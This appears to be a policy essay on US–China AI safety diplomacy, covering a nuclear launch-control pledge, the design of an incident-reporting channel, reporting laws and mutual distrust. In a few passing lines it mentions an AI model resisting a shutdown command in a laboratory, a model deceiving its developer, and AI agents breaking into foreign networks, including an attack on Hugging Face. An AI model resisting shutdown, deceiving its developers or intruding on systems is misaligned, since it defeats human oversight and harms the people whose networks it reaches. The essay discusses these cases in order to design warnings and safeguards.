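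The promises that outsiders can check most easily are also the easiest to keep. For example, the two governments can hold a meeting without changing how they build or use AI. The nuclear promise could affect hundreds of millions of lives, but neither government can check whether the other is keeping it.

### The nuclear statement

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real surprise attack would involve far more, and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds rather than missile launches.

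A simple calculation shows what a person can add. The numbers are invented. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

If war is already close and the chance of an attack that day is one in 100, the same alarm is about 99% likely to be real. A good decision therefore depends on knowing what is happening in the world as well as on the quality of the sensors. An AI system could also take the news into account, but its designers would have few real nuclear crises to train or test it on.

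Both governments have a strong interest in keeping this promise, since a leader who let a machine order a launch would give up the most important power of the office. That makes it more believable than most promises that can't be checked. An officer inside either government who objects to a plan for automated launches can also now cite the president's promise.

However, the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A computer could still choose the targets, assess the warning and recommend a launch to a president who has a few minutes to respond. The president would still have made the decision, so the promise would be kept even if nobody had time to check the computer's advice. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went further than the joint statement and said it would keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision and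 carrying it out.

A country can hide such a system for years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could send launch orders to the country's missiles if a nuclear attack had cut off its leaders. According to most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch. The American public learned about Perimeter in 1993, when the nuclear specialist Bruce Blair described it in *The New York Times*. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Perimeter had been in service for about eight years.

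An inspector would face the same difficulty today. Launch procedures are among a government's most closely guarded secrets, partly because an enemy who understood them could try to block a retaliatory strike. As with drones, engineers could change the software after an inspection, and the program would be too small to detect with methods designed to find large training runs.

In a collection of expert views published in Concordia AI's newsletter, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says he thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes persuading Britain, France and Russia to join the statement and adding more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. For example, the two countries could agree that no AI system may send a launch order, or that a president must hear from a person who has independently checked any warning of an attack.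 Neither country could confirm that the other was complying, but a defector or a leaked manual could reveal a clear breach. Under the present wording, the same evidence might only lead to a dispute about what "control" means.

### What an incident channel needs

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An incident channel is meant to prevent this. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could tell the Chinese government what was happening and help it stop the intrusion, but only if American officials already knew about it.

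OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, nine days after it began. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, so the deadline would have been 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. A 24-hour deadline applies only when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attack might not have qualified as a critical incident, because the law counts loss of control only when it causes death or injury, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

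New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. No federal law requires AI developers in general to report such incidents to the federal government.

China requires faster reporting of cyber incidents. Since November 2025, companies have had to report the more serious ones to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. These rules would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a power company. It is less clear that they would cover a model that resisted a shutdown command inside a laboratory without harming any network, although another country running the same model might badly want to know about it.

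**A threshold.** The two governments need to decide which incidents to report. Suppose that a country has 1,000 AI incidents a year, ten of which could harm the other country. If officials pass on 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest, they will send

9 + 99 = 108

alerts, and only one in 12 will be serious. The people receiving them may soon stop paying attention. If officials pass on only 60% of the dangerous incidents and 1% of the rest, they will send about 16 alerts, more than a third of them serious, but the other country will not hear about four of the dangerous incidents. The numbers are only illustrative.

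Under the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, a government must notify the organisation if it answers yes to any two of four questions, including whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected and whether it could spread abroad. A similar rule for AI could ask whether a system had acted outside its operators' control, whether it had reached foreign computers, and whether it was still active.

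The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Bessent told Axios that his talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological attacks. But Brown notes that China's spy chief had recently warned of AI-driven "cognitive" warfare against the government. If Beijing reported a chatbot's answers about Tiananmen as a security incident, the Americans would probably dismiss the report and might take the next Chinese alert less seriously.

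Both governments need staff who can answer at any hour and tell a serious incident from a trivial one. Neither appears to have named the agencies that will do this, but both have candidates.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Send and receive messages day and night | The State Department centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Russia | The foreign ministry or CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team |
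| Judge a cyber incident | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | CNCERT/CC |
| Judge how a model behaved | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Order companies to provide information | No agency has a general power over AI developers | The Cyberspace Administration of China |

The State Department centre grew out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their two centres for serious cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to send Russia a warning about its interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any interference.

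A government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel between technical staff might be more likely to stay open during such a dispute than one that needed a minister's approval for each call. But more junior staff might be afraid to admit a mistake to a foreign government without asking their superiors first.

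**Protection of secrets.** A useful alert could expose things a company or government wants to hide. If it described the software flaw an agent had used, the receiving country's spies could exploit the same flaw elsewhere. American officials would especially worry about this if their alerts went to CNCERT/CC, which shares its database of flaws with an office of China's Ministry of State Security. The sender could leave out the flaw and provide the addresses the agent was working from, the names of files it had left behind, and advice on blocking it. The victim could act on this without learning how the model worked.

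This would also help with trust. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, and the victim could not directly check this. But the victim could quickly check whether the addresses and file names were accurate. A government that sent enough information to end the attack would be giving up what the attack was supposed to achieve, which it would not have to do if it only apologised.

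Even a good channel can't reveal an incident that a government has decided to hide. After the Chernobyl disaster, countries agreed on a treaty that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could harm their neighbours. Radiation detectors abroad can pick up a serious release, so members don't have to rely only on those reports. A foreign company might similarly notice an AI agent in its network, but it wouldn't detect a near-miss that never left the laboratory.

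### Is Beijing negotiating in good faith?

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, believes that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that Washington has to apply pressure first. China's conduct gives his view some support. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended nuclear arms control talks that could have made both countries safer, in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. China's 2015 promise to stop commercial hacking also came only after Washington had prepared sanctions.

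But the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. In that time China has joined talks on AI, gone two years without any and then joined again, so this pressure alone does not explain its behaviour. Pressure could also make Chinese officials hide accidents, if they expected Washington to use an accident to justify more restrictions.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have argued for talks confined to risks that neither government wants. Several Chinese experts agree. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers limited projects, such as comparing safety tests and rehearsing how each side would respond to an AI emergency.

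The amount of good faith the talks require depends on what each side would have to give up. If the two countries agreed to limit the size of their models, the one that cheated could gain a lasting lead, and McGuire's warning would be very important. Sharing alerts about an escaped AI agent requires much less good faith, because the recipient can test the information and would mainly lose some time if it proved false.

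Even narrow talks carry a risk, however, because Beijing might use them to discourage new limits on chips. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral" of American export controls and saw Trump as its best option. Keeping chips off the agenda in September reduced this risk, but either government could still link the subjects privately.

Bessent believes China has its own reasons to take part. He told Axios that the Chinese had not realised how powerful their open models were until Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent is an American official describing what Beijing thinks, and he had an interest in presenting his talks as promising. But if he is right, China would want a warning about its own models as much as Washington would.

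### What Chinese experts want

Xiao also wants the two countries to discuss their terminology and how they classify risks. Chinese officials use "AI safety" for everything from loss of control to foreign export controls, so the two governments could sign a promise to reduce "severe AI risks" and then work on different problems.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says any exchange must be mutual. She wants both countries to share incident reports and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessments that the United States designed alone. She also wants countries in the Global South to take part. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argues instead that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective rules. The newsletter notes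 that none of these views is official policy, though they help shape the debate in China.

Chinese experts complain that American companies disclose too little about their strongest models. The complaint has some merit, because the best American models are mostly closed, while anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese ones. It is weaker for accidents, because American companies were more open about those than Chinese companies in 2026.

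### Doubts about Washington

Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). They cited the partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and predicted that the United States would tighten its controls anyway. After the summit, Trump said that China wanted to slow America down because China was behind. When each side treats the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness, an official who proposes a real precaution may seem to be admitting that their country is losing.

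The commentators were right about the controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to The Straits Times, Bessent's Treasury had helped to draft the measures. The department leading the AI dialogue was therefore also working on the restrictions that China most resents. The United States had similarly extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, two weeks after trade talks with China in Madrid.

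The new chip rules did not break any of the AI commitments, since none of them mentions chips. Xi kept calling for cooperation on AI after the rules came out, which is slight evidence against the view that Beijing will abandon safety talks whenever it is angry. But he gave up little by doing so, and his commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures that same week.

Chinese officials also have to consider who will govern the United States next. Their talks with Biden's officials lapsed, and the current talks depend heavily on Trump, who has about two years left in office. On 3 November his party lost control of both houses of Congress. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that this had left Trump less able to deliver what he had promised. If China tells Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, Trump's successor will have that information too, and may use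 it to argue for new sanctions.
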